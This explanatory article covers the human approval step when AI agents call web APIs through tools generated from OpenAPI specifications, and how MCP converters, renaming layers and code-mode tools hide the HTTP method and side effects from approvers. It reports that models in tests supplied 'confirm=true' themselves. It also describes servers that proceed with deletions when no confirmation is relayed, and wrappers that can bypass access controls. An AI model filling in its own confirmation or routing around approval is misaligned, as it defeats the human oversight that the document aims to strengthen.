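# What a person approves when an AI agent calls an API through a generated tool

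## Tools, APIs and the approval step

Before an AI agent changes something in an outside service, the program running it may ask a person to allow or refuse the change. That person may see little more than the name of the tool being called, such as `updateContact`. The service receives a web request with a method, an address and a body, and the tool's name doesn't determine any of these.

An *agent* here is a language model that a program runs in a loop and that can call tools to act on other systems. A *tool* is a function that the model calls by writing its name and inputs (the arguments). Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result. Often the function calls an *API* (application programming interface), the part of a service that other programs use instead of the screens and buttons made for people. Each request to a web API goes to an *endpoint*, a server address and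 path such as api.example.com/v2/contacts/4812, where 4812 identifies one contact in a customer database.

### A specification entry, line by line

Many providers describe their APIs in an *OpenAPI specification*, a machine-readable file that lists the endpoints, methods, inputs and outputs. Software can turn the entries of such a file into tools without anyone writing the tools by hand, and the results are *generated tools*. Here is a short entry, invented for illustration:

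```yaml
servers:
  - url: https://api.example.com/v2
paths:
  /contacts/{contactId}:
    put:
      operationId: updateContact
      summary: Update a contact
      parameters:
        - name: contactId
          in: path
          required: true
          schema: { type: integer }
      requestBody:
        content:
          application/json:
            schema: { $ref: '#/components/schemas/Contact' }
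      responses:
        '200': { description: The contact after the change }
```

The line under `servers` gives the base address, and `/contacts/{contactId}` is the path that follows it, with braces marking where a contact's number goes. `put` is the *HTTP method*, or verb, of the request. `operationId` is the entry's label, unique within the file, and generators usually base the tool's name on it. `summary` is free text for human readers. `parameters` lists the one input that goes into the path, a required whole number. `requestBody` describes the data that the client sends, which here is in JSON (a common text format for structured data) and follows a pattern named `Contact`. The `$ref` line only points to that pattern, which is elsewhere in the file; suppose that it lists a name, an email address, a phone number and notes, all optional. `responses` describes what comes back, and 200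 is HTTP's code for success.

Only the word `put` gives any indication of what happens to the old record, and a tool name made from `operationId` omits that word. The service might also mail the customer a notice whenever an email address changes, and the provider doesn't have to mention this in the entry. A *side effect* is any change that a call causes outside the conversation, including this notice.

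### What the HTTP methods mean

HTTP is the protocol programs use to request things from web servers. Its current standard is RFC 9110, *HTTP Semantics* (2022), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. RFC 5789 separately defines the PATCH method. The table draws on *HTTP request methods* from MDN, a reference work for web developers, and on Infusionsoft's developer guide *HTTP Methods*, which tabulates the properties from RFC 9110. "Record" means whatever the address identifies.

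| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | A copy of the record | Yes | Yes |
| POST | That the service take in and process the data sent, often to create something | No | Not guaranteed |
| PUT | That the data sent replace the whole record | No | Yes |
| PATCH | A change to part of the record | No | Not guaranteed |
| DELETE | Removal of the record | No | Yes |

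An HTTP method is *safe* if a client that uses it doesn't ask the server to change anything. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains that the server may still write a log entry or count the visit, because the client didn't request those changes. The protocol doesn't enforce safety, so a badly built service could delete a record when it receives a GET.

A method is *idempotent* if sending the same request several times leaves the server in the same state as sending it once. This matters when a reply gets lost and the software tries again. A repeated DELETE leaves the contact deleted, but a repeated POST may place a second order, so that one approval leads to two purchases. Idempotent methods can still do harm, since PUT and DELETE are both idempotent but unsafe.

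The important difference for the entry above is between PUT and PATCH. Suppose contact 4812 has a name, an email address, a phone number and two years of notes, and the agent sends a body containing only a new email address. With PATCH, the service changes the email address and leaves the rest alone. *PUT*, the standard's section on that method (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines it as a request that the state of the target be "created or replaced" with the state in the message. Since the message contains only the new email address, a service that follows the standard will keep that address and drop the name, the phone number and the notes. If contact 4812 doesn't exist, the client is asking the service to create it.

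The name `updateContact` fits both operations, and the model supplies the same arguments for both, the number 4812 and the new address. A person who sees the name and every argument still cannot tell whether the call will erase the notes.

The HTTP method is only partial evidence of what a call will do. A service may reject the short PUT because a field is missing, or its developers may have built PUT as a partial update, contrary to the standard. The effect of PATCH depends on the format of the changes in the body. Setting an email address gives the same result however often the request arrives, but appending a note does not, which is why, as DevToolkit notes, RFC 5789 does not guarantee that PATCH is idempotent in general. POST is the least informative of the five because developers use it for payments and also for searches whose terms do not fit into a URL. A newer method, QUERY, is meant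 for such searches. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft definition, specifies it as safe and idempotent although the request carries a body, and http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as RFC 10008.

### The path of a tool call

The Model Context Protocol, or *MCP*, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its newest revision dates from 28 July 2026. MCP's main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the post announcing that revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

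The protocol divides the work between a *host application* and an *MCP server*. The host application runs the agent and is the program the user works in, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. The MCP server offers the tools. The host creates a separate connector, called a "client", for each server (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). Here, "host application" includes its clients, because the distinction between them makes no difference to the approver.

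Before a tool is called, the host application sends the server a `tools/list` message, and the server replies with its tools. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool's definition has a name, a description and a schema for the inputs. It can also include a display title, icons, a schema for the output and *annotations* (labels that mark a tool as read-only, for example). The definition has no field for an HTTP method or an endpoint. A server's author can write both into the description but doesn't have to.

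The host application passes the list to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The protocol's term for this arrangement is "model-controlled": the model can find and invoke tools on its own, from the context and the user's instructions. The host application then sends the server a `tools/call` message, whose core for the invented contact service would look like this:

```json
{ "name": "updateContact",
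  "arguments": { "contactId": 4812, "email": "ana@example.org" } }
```

The server looks up the operation behind the name, puts the number into the path, adds whatever credentials the API demands, and sends a different message to a different machine:

```http
PUT /v2/contacts/4812 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Content-Type: application/json

{ "email": "ana@example.org" }
```

MCP covers the exchange between the host application and the server, but not the server's request to the API. The API sends its response to the server, which wraps it in a result for the host application. The model then reads that result and continues.

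The July revision added two required headers that could mislead someone watching the traffic. When the host application and server communicate over the web, each message must now carry `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, so that intermediate programs can route or block calls without opening the body. In the release post's example, `Mcp-Method` is `tools/call` and `Mcp-Name` is the tool's name. The message is sent as a POST, and would be whether the server went on to read a contact or delete one. The HTTP method that matters to the approver first appears in the next step, when the MCP server calls the API.

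### Two places to ask a person

Software can ask the user a question at two points on this path. One is before the host application forwards the call, when it can show an *approval prompt*, a message that holds the call until someone allows or refuses it. At that point the host application has the tool's name and description, any annotations, and the arguments. It does not have the API request, because the server has not built it yet.

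The other point comes after the call has reached the server, when the server can ask the user a question through the host application. This is called *elicitation*. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes a plain-language message and, in the ordinary form, a few simple fields to fill in. The user can accept, decline, or dismiss the question without choosing, and the host application must show which server is asking. The server has the method and the endpoint, so its author could have the message read "Replace the whole record of contact 4812?"

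The way elicitation works changed in July. Before then, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a server that needed a confirmation sent its own request to the client while still handling the call. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server instead ends the exchange with a result marked "input required" that contains the question. The host application shows the question to the user, then sends the original call again with the answer attached. The server may send a question only if the host application has declared that it supports elicitation, and the server must not rely on receiving the second call.

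Neither the host application nor the server has full information about the other. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Neither Side Confirms* that the server cannot detect whether the host has already prompted the user. The user may therefore be asked twice about one action, or not at all. They also do not count a required tool argument such as `confirm=true` as confirmation. The model fills in the arguments, so it can supply this one itself, as models did in their tests.

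### What the specification requires

The Model Context Protocol has a one-sentence rule on human approval. In the July 2026 revision, a person **SHOULD** always be in the loop and able "to deny tool invocations". The sentence is unchanged from the November 2024 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2024), though much else in the protocol has been redesigned.

In technical standards, a capitalised MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason, after weighing the consequences. A host application that never asks anyone for approval can therefore still conform to MCP. Under the security section of the same page, servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, though the page doesn't define "sensitive", and SHOULD show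 the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. The protocol also prescribes no particular way of interacting with the user, so it leaves open how a client asks.

The overview page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has stricter-sounding wording: hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". However, the "must" is in lower case, and under the same page's rules the key words are binding only in capitals. The page also acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. This seems accurate, since an MCP server that receives a message cannot check whether a person approved it.

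Even a host application that followed every recommendation would not give the approver of `updateContact` enough information. The recommendation is to show a tool's inputs, with the stated purpose of preventing data leaks through them. The inputs here are a number and an email address, and they do not include the HTTP method, PUT.

Yao and colleagues observe that the specification also does not settle whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host application cannot relay its request for confirmation. They describe a database server whose tool for deleting an entire database requests confirmation by elicitation, but proceeds without it if the host application lacks that feature. When this server is connected to Cline, a coding assistant, or LibreChat, a chat program, under default settings, it deletes the database without either the server or the host application asking the user.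 A server for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, also proceeds by default when elicitation is unavailable. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default on the grounds that clients already require approval for destructive calls, but most of the open-source host applications that Yao and colleagues examined do not. They propose letting a host application declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server would need to refuse only when nobody had been asked. The server would still have to trust the host application's declaration.

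### Tool, request and effects

An approver needs to know which tool is about to run, which request the server will send, and what effects will follow. They can know any one of these without knowing the others.

A tool's name may not be enough to identify it, because names have to be unique only within one server. Two servers can each offer a tool named `search`, and even the name a server gives itself may not be unique. An approver who has identified the right tool on the right server may still not know what request it will send, as with `updateContact`. Conversely, an engineer reading the API's log sees a PUT to contact 4812, but the log may not show which tool or agent caused it.

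A user can understand what an API call will do without seeing the request. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, writes in MCP's release post that elicitation will let its tools confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it. The price is probably the consequence that matters most to the user, who can decide without seeing the endpoint. However, even the full request may not show every effect. Someone who approves the change to contact 4812 after seeing the method, address and body can't tell from them that the service will mail the customer a notice.

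## How an API specification becomes a tool, and what the conversion hides

When an API already has an OpenAPI specification, developers usually generate its tools from that file instead of writing one by hand for each endpoint. Lane (2026), in *The MCP Layer Is Being Built Outside The Contract*, counts at least seven vendors whose products do this.

The server needs the HTTP method, path and address to send a request, so a converter splits each entry in two and keeps these details in one part. Glama's *listPets*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the code of an open-source converter from Tyk, which sells API-management software. For each operation, this code builds one object with the tool's name, description and inputs, and another with the method, the path template, the server address, the place of each input in the request and the security requirements. The host application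 and the model receive part of the first object, while the second stays on the server.

### Reading the operations

The converter goes through each method under each path in the specification and either makes a tool for it or skips it. FastMCP, a Python toolkit for building MCP servers, makes a tool for every endpoint by default. A developer can add rules that exclude endpoints by method, path pattern, or tag (a category label in the specification).

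Before version 2.8.0, FastMCP turned GET operations into *resources*, MCP's term for data that a host application can read, and turned only the other operations into tools. An approver who knew this could infer that a tool call used a method other than GET. FastMCP now turns all of these operations into tools because most host applications support only tools, so reads and writes appear in one list.

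The host application receives no list of the operations the converter left out. Tyk's open-source converter writes a line to its log and skips any operation that lacks an operationId. Suppose a service offers both PATCH and PUT for contacts, but only the PUT has an operationId. The agent then has one tool for changing a contact, and that tool replaces the whole record. Neither the model nor the approver can see that the service also offers a partial update through PATCH.

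### Making a name

Most converters start from the operationId when naming a tool. As Lane points out, this field was originally meant to name functions in client libraries, and it is often missing or machine-generated. He gives `getUsersV2ById_1` as an example of a label that makes a poor tool name.

Tidier names can carry less information about the request. FastAPI-MCP converts APIs written with FastAPI, a Python framework. When a developer supplies no operationId, FastAPI generates one from the function's name, the path and the method, such as `read_user_users__user_id__get`. FastAPI-MCP's documentation warns that such names can be cryptic and recommends an explicit one, such as `get_user_info`. That name is easier to read, but it omits the path, and although it begins with "get", a developer could give the same name to a POST.

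FastMCP names a tool after its operationId, up to the first double underscore, which would shorten the machine-made label above to `read_user_users`. If there is no operationId, it uses the summary, and if that is also missing, the method and path. It then converts or removes spaces and special characters, cuts the name to 56 characters, and appends a number if another tool already has the same name. If a provider gave its PUT and PATCH entries the same summary, "Update contact", and no operationIds, the two tool names would differ only by a number, and an approver could not tell from them which tool replaced the record.

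Another open-source converter, also on Glama, shortens names more aggressively. It splits the label into words, deletes common ones and abbreviates others using a list. If the name is still longer than 64 characters, a limit that some model interfaces impose, it strips vowels from the longer words. As a last resort, it cuts the name short and adds four characters of a hash, a code computed from the original label. The hash helps keep long names distinct, but a person can't recover the missing words from it.

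A third converter ignores the operationId and builds the tool's name from the path. In its tests, which Glama also publishes, a pet API has the operations `getPet` and `updatePet` at one path, and they become the tools `pet_id_get` and `pet_id_put`. An approver can read the method in these names, but the converter adds it only when two names would otherwise collide. When a test exposes the GET for `/channels` but not the POST, the tool is just `channels`. By the same rule, a server that offered only the PUT for pets would name the tool `pet_id`, so an administrator who hides the read operation also removes "put" from the name of the write operation.

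Tyk's commercial gateway, a separate product from its open-source converter, derives a tool's name from the method and path only when the operation has no operationId. If another tool already has that name, the gateway adds an eight-character hash. If two operations share an operationId, the gateway won't save the configuration until someone renames one. In most of these converters, the tool's name includes the method only if the provider omitted the operationId.

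### Merging the inputs

An HTTP request can carry inputs in its path, query string (the part of an address after the question mark), headers and body. A tool call has a single set of named arguments, so a converter has to fit all the inputs into it. Google describes this as a convenience in Apigee, its API-management product, because the model can supply data without following the structure of the underlying API. FastMCP also flattens request bodies, because models fill in flat lists most reliably.

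The approver can't see where each input goes in the request, and this can change what the input means. In a hypothetical tool call, the argument `status: "inactive"` might limit the operation to contacts that are already inactive if it goes in the query string, but make contacts inactive if it goes in the body.

Some converters show an input's location when two inputs would otherwise have the same name. Tyk's gateway renames a path input `id` to `path_id` if it collides with another input, and leaves unique names unchanged. Tyk's open-source converter, by contrast, stores inputs by name alone, so a path input and a query input both called `id` become one argument, and the request builder copies its value to both places. The converter first labels each input with its location. When it registers the tool, it keeps only each input's name, type, description and required status, and drops the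 location label, the default value and any list of permitted values.

Some arguments that the approver sees never reach the API. By default, FastMCP logs a warning and drops any argument that the operation doesn't declare. If a model adds `dry_run: true` to a deletion and the API has no such option, a person who reads the arguments may approve what looks like a dry run, and FastMCP will then send the real deletion. With strict validation turned on, the call fails instead. Tyk's gateway accepts arguments for headers such as `Cookie` and `Authorization` but leaves them off the request.

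An upgrade can make the same approved arguments produce a different API request, even if the tool looks the same. According to its July 2026 documentation, FastMCP omitted query inputs whose value was an empty string. According to the current documentation, it sends them, because some APIs treat a blank value differently from a missing one.

### Copying the description and storing the request

The vowel-stripping converter on Glama adds the method and path to a tool's description only if the specification has no description for the operation. It then writes a sentence of the form "Make a PUT request to /contacts/{contactId}". If the provider wrote a description, the converter uses that text instead, which may not mention the method.

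Tyk's open-source converter prepares a description for each tool and two annotations that record the path and the method, but it leaves all three out when it registers the tool. The registered tool has only a name, a list of inputs and the function to run. Glama's *OpenAPI to MCP Server* lists three example tools for this converter, `listPets`, `createPet` and `getPetById`, each with a dash where the description should be.

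A developer can add the missing HTTP method and path to every tool description by supplying FastMCP with a function that modifies each tool after generation. FastMCP also passes the specification's tags to the host application as metadata by default, but its documentation describes no such default for the method.

The server address is harder to find out, because even the specification may give the wrong one. Tyk's open-source converter uses the first address in the specification unless its own configuration supplies another. Aklivity's *OpenAPI Specs as Tools*, which documents the gateway Zilla, explains that the specification often gives a public address, which may not be where the gateway should send requests, so Zilla has a setting to override it. A tool called `delete_contact` could act on a test database or the live one, depending on a line of configuration that the approver never sees.

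When a call arrives, the request builder in Tyk's open-source converter assembles the request from the stored half of the entry. Just before sending it, the builder writes the method and full address to the server's log, where the approver is unlikely to see them.

### An invented example: changing one phone number

Here is a fuller version of the invented contact service from the opening section. A contact now has an optional name, email address, phone number and postal address, and the operation has a new input called `notify`. The base address is still https://api.example.com/v2.

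```yaml
/contacts/{contactId}:
  put:
    operationId: updateContact
    summary: Update a contact
    parameters:
      - name: contactId
        in: path
        required: true
        schema: { type: integer }
      - name: notify
        in: query
        description: Email the customer about the change
        schema: { type: boolean, default: true }
    requestBody:
      content:
        application/json:
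          schema:
            type: object
            properties:
              name: { type: string }
              email: { type: string }
              phone: { type: string }
              address: { type: string }
```

Suppose that the converter writes names in lower case with underscores, as Zilla does, and keeps default values. The host application receives this tool:

```json
{ "name": "update_contact",
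  "description": "Update a contact",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "contactId": { "type": "integer" },
      "notify": { "type": "boolean", "default": true,
        "description": "Email the customer about the change" },
      "name": { "type": "string" },
      "email": { "type": "string" },
      "phone": { "type": "string" },
      "address": { "type": "string" } },
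    "required": ["contactId"] } }
```

The server keeps the HTTP method (PUT), the address and the path. It also keeps a record that `contactId` belongs in the path, `notify` in the query string and the other four inputs in the body.

A user asks the agent to change one customer's phone number. The model picks `update_contact` and supplies the two values that seem necessary:

```json
{ "contactId": 4812, "phone": "555-0142" }
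```

The server turns them into this request:

```http
PUT /v2/contacts/4812 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Content-Type: application/json

{ "phone": "555-0142" }
```

This service follows the standard for PUT, so contact 4812 now contains only a phone number, and the name, email address and postal address are gone. Because the query string doesn't include `notify`, the service also defaults to `notify=true` and emails the customer about the change at the address it had on file before the update.

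The table compares what a person could learn from each of the four sources.

| | Tool name | Arguments | Request | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which contact changes | No | 4812 | 4812 | No |
| The new phone number | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether the service replaces the whole record | No | No | Yes, from PUT | Yes, from `put` |
| Which fields the contact will lose | No | No | Only if the reader knows what other fields exist | It lists the possible fields, but not which ones this call omits |
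| The values the contact will lose | No | No | No | No |
| Whether the customer gets an email | No | No | No | Yes, if the call leaves out `notify` |

An approver needs both the request and the specification to work out that the call erases three fields and sends an email. Neither contains the old values, which are only in the service's database. An approval prompt could show the approver what is about to be erased if the record were read before the call.

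The host application did have one of the missing facts, since the tool definition it received includes the default for `notify`. But an approval prompt that lists only the call's arguments leaves out every input the model didn't set. With Tyk's open-source converter, the host application wouldn't have had the default either.

The model works from the same definition. "Update a contact" does not show that the server would use PUT, so an explanation the model writes for the approver may leave this out too.

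An approver could easily think the short call is more cautious than the safe one. To change one field through PUT safely, an agent should first read the record, then send all of it back with the new phone number. The arguments would then list the customer's name, email address and postal address as well as the number.

### Renaming layers

Many products let an administrator put new names on top of the generated ones. This can help the model, which chooses a tool largely by its name and description. Lane observes that API descriptions address a developer who has the documentation open in another tab, whereas a model needs to know when to use a tool and what the tool doesn't do. FastMCP's documentation advises against mirroring an API to a model, because models perform "significantly better" with tools designed for them. MuleSoft's *MCP Tool Mapping Policy*, which documents a feature of an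 integration company's gateway, says the feature aims to simplify prompts and improve the model's comprehension. It also suggests renaming tools to give those from different servers a consistent style, or to distinguish tools that share a name.

Renaming a tool can also take information away from the approver. *MCP from OpenAPI Specs*, the documentation for another gateway, LiteLLM, gives an example in which `petstore_mcp-findPetsByStatus` becomes "List Available Pets". The new name leaves out the server and the search by status, and it mentions only available pets, although the tool also returns pending and sold ones. This does little harm for a search, but the same setting can rename a tool that deletes records.

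MuleSoft's policy can rename whole families of tools by pattern, for instance changing every `get_` prefix to `fetch_`. A hypothetical but equally valid rule could change every `replace_` to `update_` for consistency, removing the one word that warned an approver about lost data. A pattern rule can't supply new descriptions, so the tools would keep their original ones, whether or not those mentioned replacement.

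The policy also translates names back when a call comes in. If a person approves `weather_lookup`, the MCP server behind the gateway receives `get_weather`. Someone who later compares the approval with that server's records needs the mapping, which the gateway records only if an administrator turns on logging for it.

Input names can change as well. In Aklivity's example, the agent fills in `category` and the API receives `tag`.

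Some tools have a separate title for people to read. *Customize Tools*, from Speakeasy, a company that generates client libraries and MCP servers, describes settings for a tool's name, title and description, and says the title appears in interfaces such as VS Code's Copilot Chat. The invented operation could therefore be `updateContact` in the specification, `update_contact` to the model and "Edit contact details" to the person approving it.

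Looking the tool up in the provider's published specification may not help. Lane searched 17,615 specifications from 7,213 providers for extra fields that control how operations become tools, and found them at only ten providers. Speakeasy's field for tool names and descriptions appeared in none of the files, although 34 other Speakeasy fields did. Lane attributes this to developers adding the field through an *overlay*, a separate file that alters the specification while the software is being built, so the altered version is never published. This is plausible because Speakeasy's documentation recommends overlays, but a search of published files can't show how many developers use the field privately.

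### One tool for many endpoints

Some servers don't offer a separate tool for each endpoint, mainly to save space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. Every tool definition takes up part of that window, leaving less room for the user's task (InfoQ, 2026).

Defining a tool for every endpoint can take a very large number of tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, has an API with over 2,500 endpoints. Carey estimates in *Code Mode* that one tool for each would take 1.17 million tokens, or roughly 470 per endpoint. Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server* gives a lower figure of about 244,000 tokens for tools with minimal input schemas. Cloudflare instead offers two generic tools, which together take about 1,000 tokens however many endpoints the API has.

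One design is a search-and-invoke pair. MuleSoft's *MCP Tools Progressive Disclosure Policy* describes a gateway that replaces the list of tools with `search_tools` and `invoke_tool`, plus any frequently used tools that an administrator chooses to keep visible. The model searches names and descriptions for a word such as "contact" and gets back the matching tools with their inputs. To change the phone number, it would then call `invoke_tool` with these arguments:

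```json
{ "name": "update_contact",
  "arguments": { "contactId": 4812, "phone": "555-0142" } }
```

When an agent calls other tools through `invoke_tool`, a prompt that shows only the tool's name looks the same whether the agent wants to look up a contact or delete one. A person who chooses "always allow" for that name may be allowing every tool behind it that the agent has permission to use. If the prompt also shows the arguments, the approver can see `update_contact` and its arguments, but not that the call sends a PUT request.

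MuleSoft's documentation warns about the same problem inside the gateway. The disclosure policy unwraps each `invoke_tool` call and passes on an ordinary call to the real tool. Administrators must place the disclosure policy ahead of any access-control policy, which would otherwise check only the outer name and let the agent bypass its restrictions. But the host application asks for approval before the call reaches the gateway, so it still receives an `invoke_tool` call regardless of the policy order.

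Cloudflare's server goes further and lets the model write programs. It has two tools, `search` and `execute`, and each takes a single input, `code`, which is JavaScript written by the model. The `search` code looks through the OpenAPI specification. The `execute` code sends requests to the API, and the server runs it in an isolated environment. In Carey's example, a search for firewall settings returns ten operations that use a mix of GET, POST, PUT and PATCH. The agent can carry out any of them through `execute`, and an approval prompt that showed only the tool's name would be the same for all ten.

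One call can also contain many requests. Here is an invented program that an agent might submit to `execute` on the contact service:

```js
async () => {
  const old = await codemode.request({
    method: "GET", path: "/contacts", query: { active: false }
  });
  for (const c of old.items) {
    await codemode.request({
      method: "DELETE", path: `/contacts/${c.id}`
    });
  }
}
```

An approver who sees this code and can read JavaScript learns more from it than from the arguments of `update_contact`, because the code includes the methods and paths. It still doesn't show which contacts it will delete, or how many, because that depends on what the first request returns, and the program sends that request only after approval. Cloudflare's *Build a Code Mode MCP server* notes that the ready-made server provides no durable approval for each request inside `execute`, so its developer must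 add any such check.

Cloudflare also documents a version in which a single tool, `code`, wraps an existing MCP server. The model writes a program that calls the wrapped tools by name. If those tools came from an API specification, the program contains a line such as `codemode.update_contact({ contactId: 4812, phone: "555-0142" })`, and even an approver who reads all the code won't find the HTTP method in it.

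## Telling from a specification whether a call changes anything

When a converter builds `update_contact`, it reads the HTTP method, `put`, in the specification but leaves it out of the tool's name and description. The converter could use the method to label each tool as reading or writing, and the host application could use that label to decide when to ask for approval. This only helps if the specification reliably indicates what an operation does.

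### GET reads, everything else writes

The simplest rule is to treat a GET as a read and any other method as a write. This roughly follows the HTTP standard (a few less common methods, such as QUERY, are also read-only), and software can apply it to thousands of operations without a person reviewing each one. But in real APIs, some GET calls change data, and some calls that use other methods only read it.

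| Request | The rule predicts | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HubSpot, a customer database: POST to `/crm/v3/objects/contacts/search` | A write | The service returns matching contacts | Needless prompt |
| Telegram's API for chat bots: GET to `sendMessage` | A read | The bot sends a message | Missed prompt |
| GitHub's GraphQL API: POST to `/graphql` with a query | A write | The service returns data | Needless prompt |
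| GitHub's GraphQL API: POST to `/graphql` with the mutation `deleteIssue` | A write | The service deletes an issue | Correct |
| Amazon's DynamoDB database: POST to `/` naming `GetItem` | A write | The service returns one item | Needless prompt |

A needless prompt takes a few seconds of the user's time and may make them less attentive to the next one. A missed prompt is usually worse, because the message is sent before anyone can object. The rule's errors are mostly needless prompts, since APIs that use POST to read data are much more common than APIs that use GET to change something.

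Telegram accepts both GET and POST for all its bot operations. Someone writing an OpenAPI entry for `sendMessage` could choose either, and that choice would determine whether the rule labels the same action a read or a write.

GraphQL is a query language for APIs in which the client sends a text describing the data or change it wants. The text normally goes to a single address by POST, so the method doesn't indicate whether the call changes data. An operation that changes data starts with the word `mutation`, but checking only the first word of the text isn't enough, because one text can contain several named operations and a separate field, `operationName`, selects the one that runs. As with GET, a badly built service could still change data in response to a query.

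In a remote-procedure API such as DynamoDB's, each request names a function for the service to run. DynamoDB takes the name from a header, and `GetItem` and `DeleteItem` are both POST requests to the same address. An OpenAPI specification allows only one POST entry per path, so a converter would normally make a single tool for all of these functions, and one label would have to cover both reading and deleting. A developer tired of approving reads might mark that tool as read-only, and deletions would then also go through without a prompt.

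### OpenAI's consequential flag

OpenAI's GPT Actions let a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured) call an outside API described by an OpenAPI specification. By default, ChatGPT treats GET operations as non-consequential and all others as consequential. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* define a field, `x-openai-isConsequential`, that overrides this default for a single operation. If the field is `true`, ChatGPT must ask the user before every call and doesn't offer an "always allow" button. If it is `false`, ChatGPT shows the button. The documentation's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room.

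Some builders used the field to get rid of prompts. In the forum thread *API permissions asked every time for GPT action*, the maker of a news GPT complained that a permission message appeared every time the GPT fetched the latest stories, and another user suggested changing the field. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, a builder reported that setting the field to `false` on a POST worked. That seems reasonable for a news lookup, but the same edit would work on a POST that charges a credit card. After the builder makes the edit, the person using the GPT sees an "always allow" button without knowing why.

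Others applied the flag in bulk. *Add OpenAI flags to OpenAPI descriptions* gives a short script that sets it to `true` for every POST in a specification, which would include any searches that use POST. Microsoft 365 Copilot reads the same field, and Microsoft advises developers to set it to `true` for any action with side effects in the outside system. Checking for side effects is a better test than checking the HTTP method, but the developer has to know what the side effects are.

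The flag will soon disappear from ChatGPT because OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, the standard date for affected Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026, and the date for some with a deferral is 11 February 2027. Creators can move their GPTs to plugins, but they have to set up a replacement for each custom action because actions don't transfer automatically.

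### MCP's four hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts its labels on the tool, where the host application can read them, rather than in the API specification. It has had four of these labels, called behaviour hints, since its March 2025 revision. A March 2026 MCP blog post lists each hint's default and the decision it is meant to inform.

| Hint | What it answers | Default | Decision it informs |
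|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | Whether to skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | If the tool changes things, can it do more than add to them? | true | Whether to show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | false | Whether to retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside entities? | true | Whether to check the output for untrusted content |

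A host application should therefore assume that a tool without annotations may change things, destroy data, do further harm if repeated, and reach outside systems. `destructiveHint` has no meaning for a read-only tool.

`destructiveHint` distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones. On a strict reading, even a careful update of a phone number is destructive, because it overwrites the old number. Many developers seem to read "destructive" more loosely, as the examples below show.

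### From the HTTP method to the hints

A converter that knew only the HTTP method could fill in three of the hints like this:

| Method | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | A case where the labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET | true | Not applicable | true | Telegram's `sendMessage` |
| POST | false | true | false | A search |
| PUT | false | true | true | A PUT that creates a new record |
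| PATCH | false | true | false | A change that only fills in an empty field |
| DELETE | false | true | true | A deletion that the user can undo |

The HTTP method gives no evidence about how to set `openWorldHint`. The right value depends partly on where the server runs, since "external" can mean outside one computer or outside a company's network.

According to the table, `update_contact`, which sends a PUT, writes, may destroy data, and is safe to repeat. The warning about data loss is right for the earlier phone-number example. But a tool that used PATCH to change only the phone number would carry the same warning, so a person can't tell from it whether the call would erase the rest of the record.

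The promise that the call is safe to repeat is also doubtful. If the software resends a full record after a lost reply, the record ends up the same, but the service may email the customer a second time. HTTP's definition of idempotence allows this because it covers only the change the client requested, which doesn't include the email.

### Other ways to set the hints

Developers who write the hints by hand can use knowledge that isn't in the specification, but they can also make mistakes that relying on the HTTP method would have prevented. IBM's documentation for a gateway marks one example tool, `create-user`, as idempotent and another, `delete-file`, as not idempotent, where HTTP conventions would normally suggest the reverse. If the `create-user` label were wrong in a real system, a retry could create two users. Developers can also easily put off writing the hints. MCP's own example server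 had annotations on one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when its maintainers merged *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), which filled in all four hints for every tool.

Another approach is to have the developer declare an effect and derive the hints from it. StackOne, which sells connectors between agents and business software, uses five effects: read, write, delete, search and execute. According to StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), a tool is read-only if all its effects are read or search, and destructive if any of them is delete. StackOne always sets `openWorldHint` to true. It never infers `idempotentHint`, because it considers the HTTP method a poor proxy when one action can involve several steps. Declaring effects avoids some of the problems with POST, because a developer can declare a search as such whatever method it uses.

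However, none of the five effects is specific to overwriting. A developer would probably declare `update_contact` as a write, and StackOne's rule would then mark it non-destructive. An action can have more than one effect, so a developer who noticed that this update can erase data could declare both write and delete, or set the hint directly.

Software can also guess from the tool's name. PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, treats words such as "set", "update" and "configure" as signs that a tool is idempotent. These approaches give different labels for the same invented tool:

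| Source of the hints for `update_contact` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations, so the defaults apply | true | false |
| The HTTP method, PUT | true | true |
| StackOne's rule, if the developer declares a write | false | Not inferred |
| The example for update tools in Nuxt's MCP toolkit | false | true |

Only the first two would warn anyone about the erased fields. The defaults do so because they are set to the worst case for every tool. A developer who copied the Nuxt example or declared a write in StackOne's scheme would have removed the warning that the host application would otherwise have taken from the defaults.

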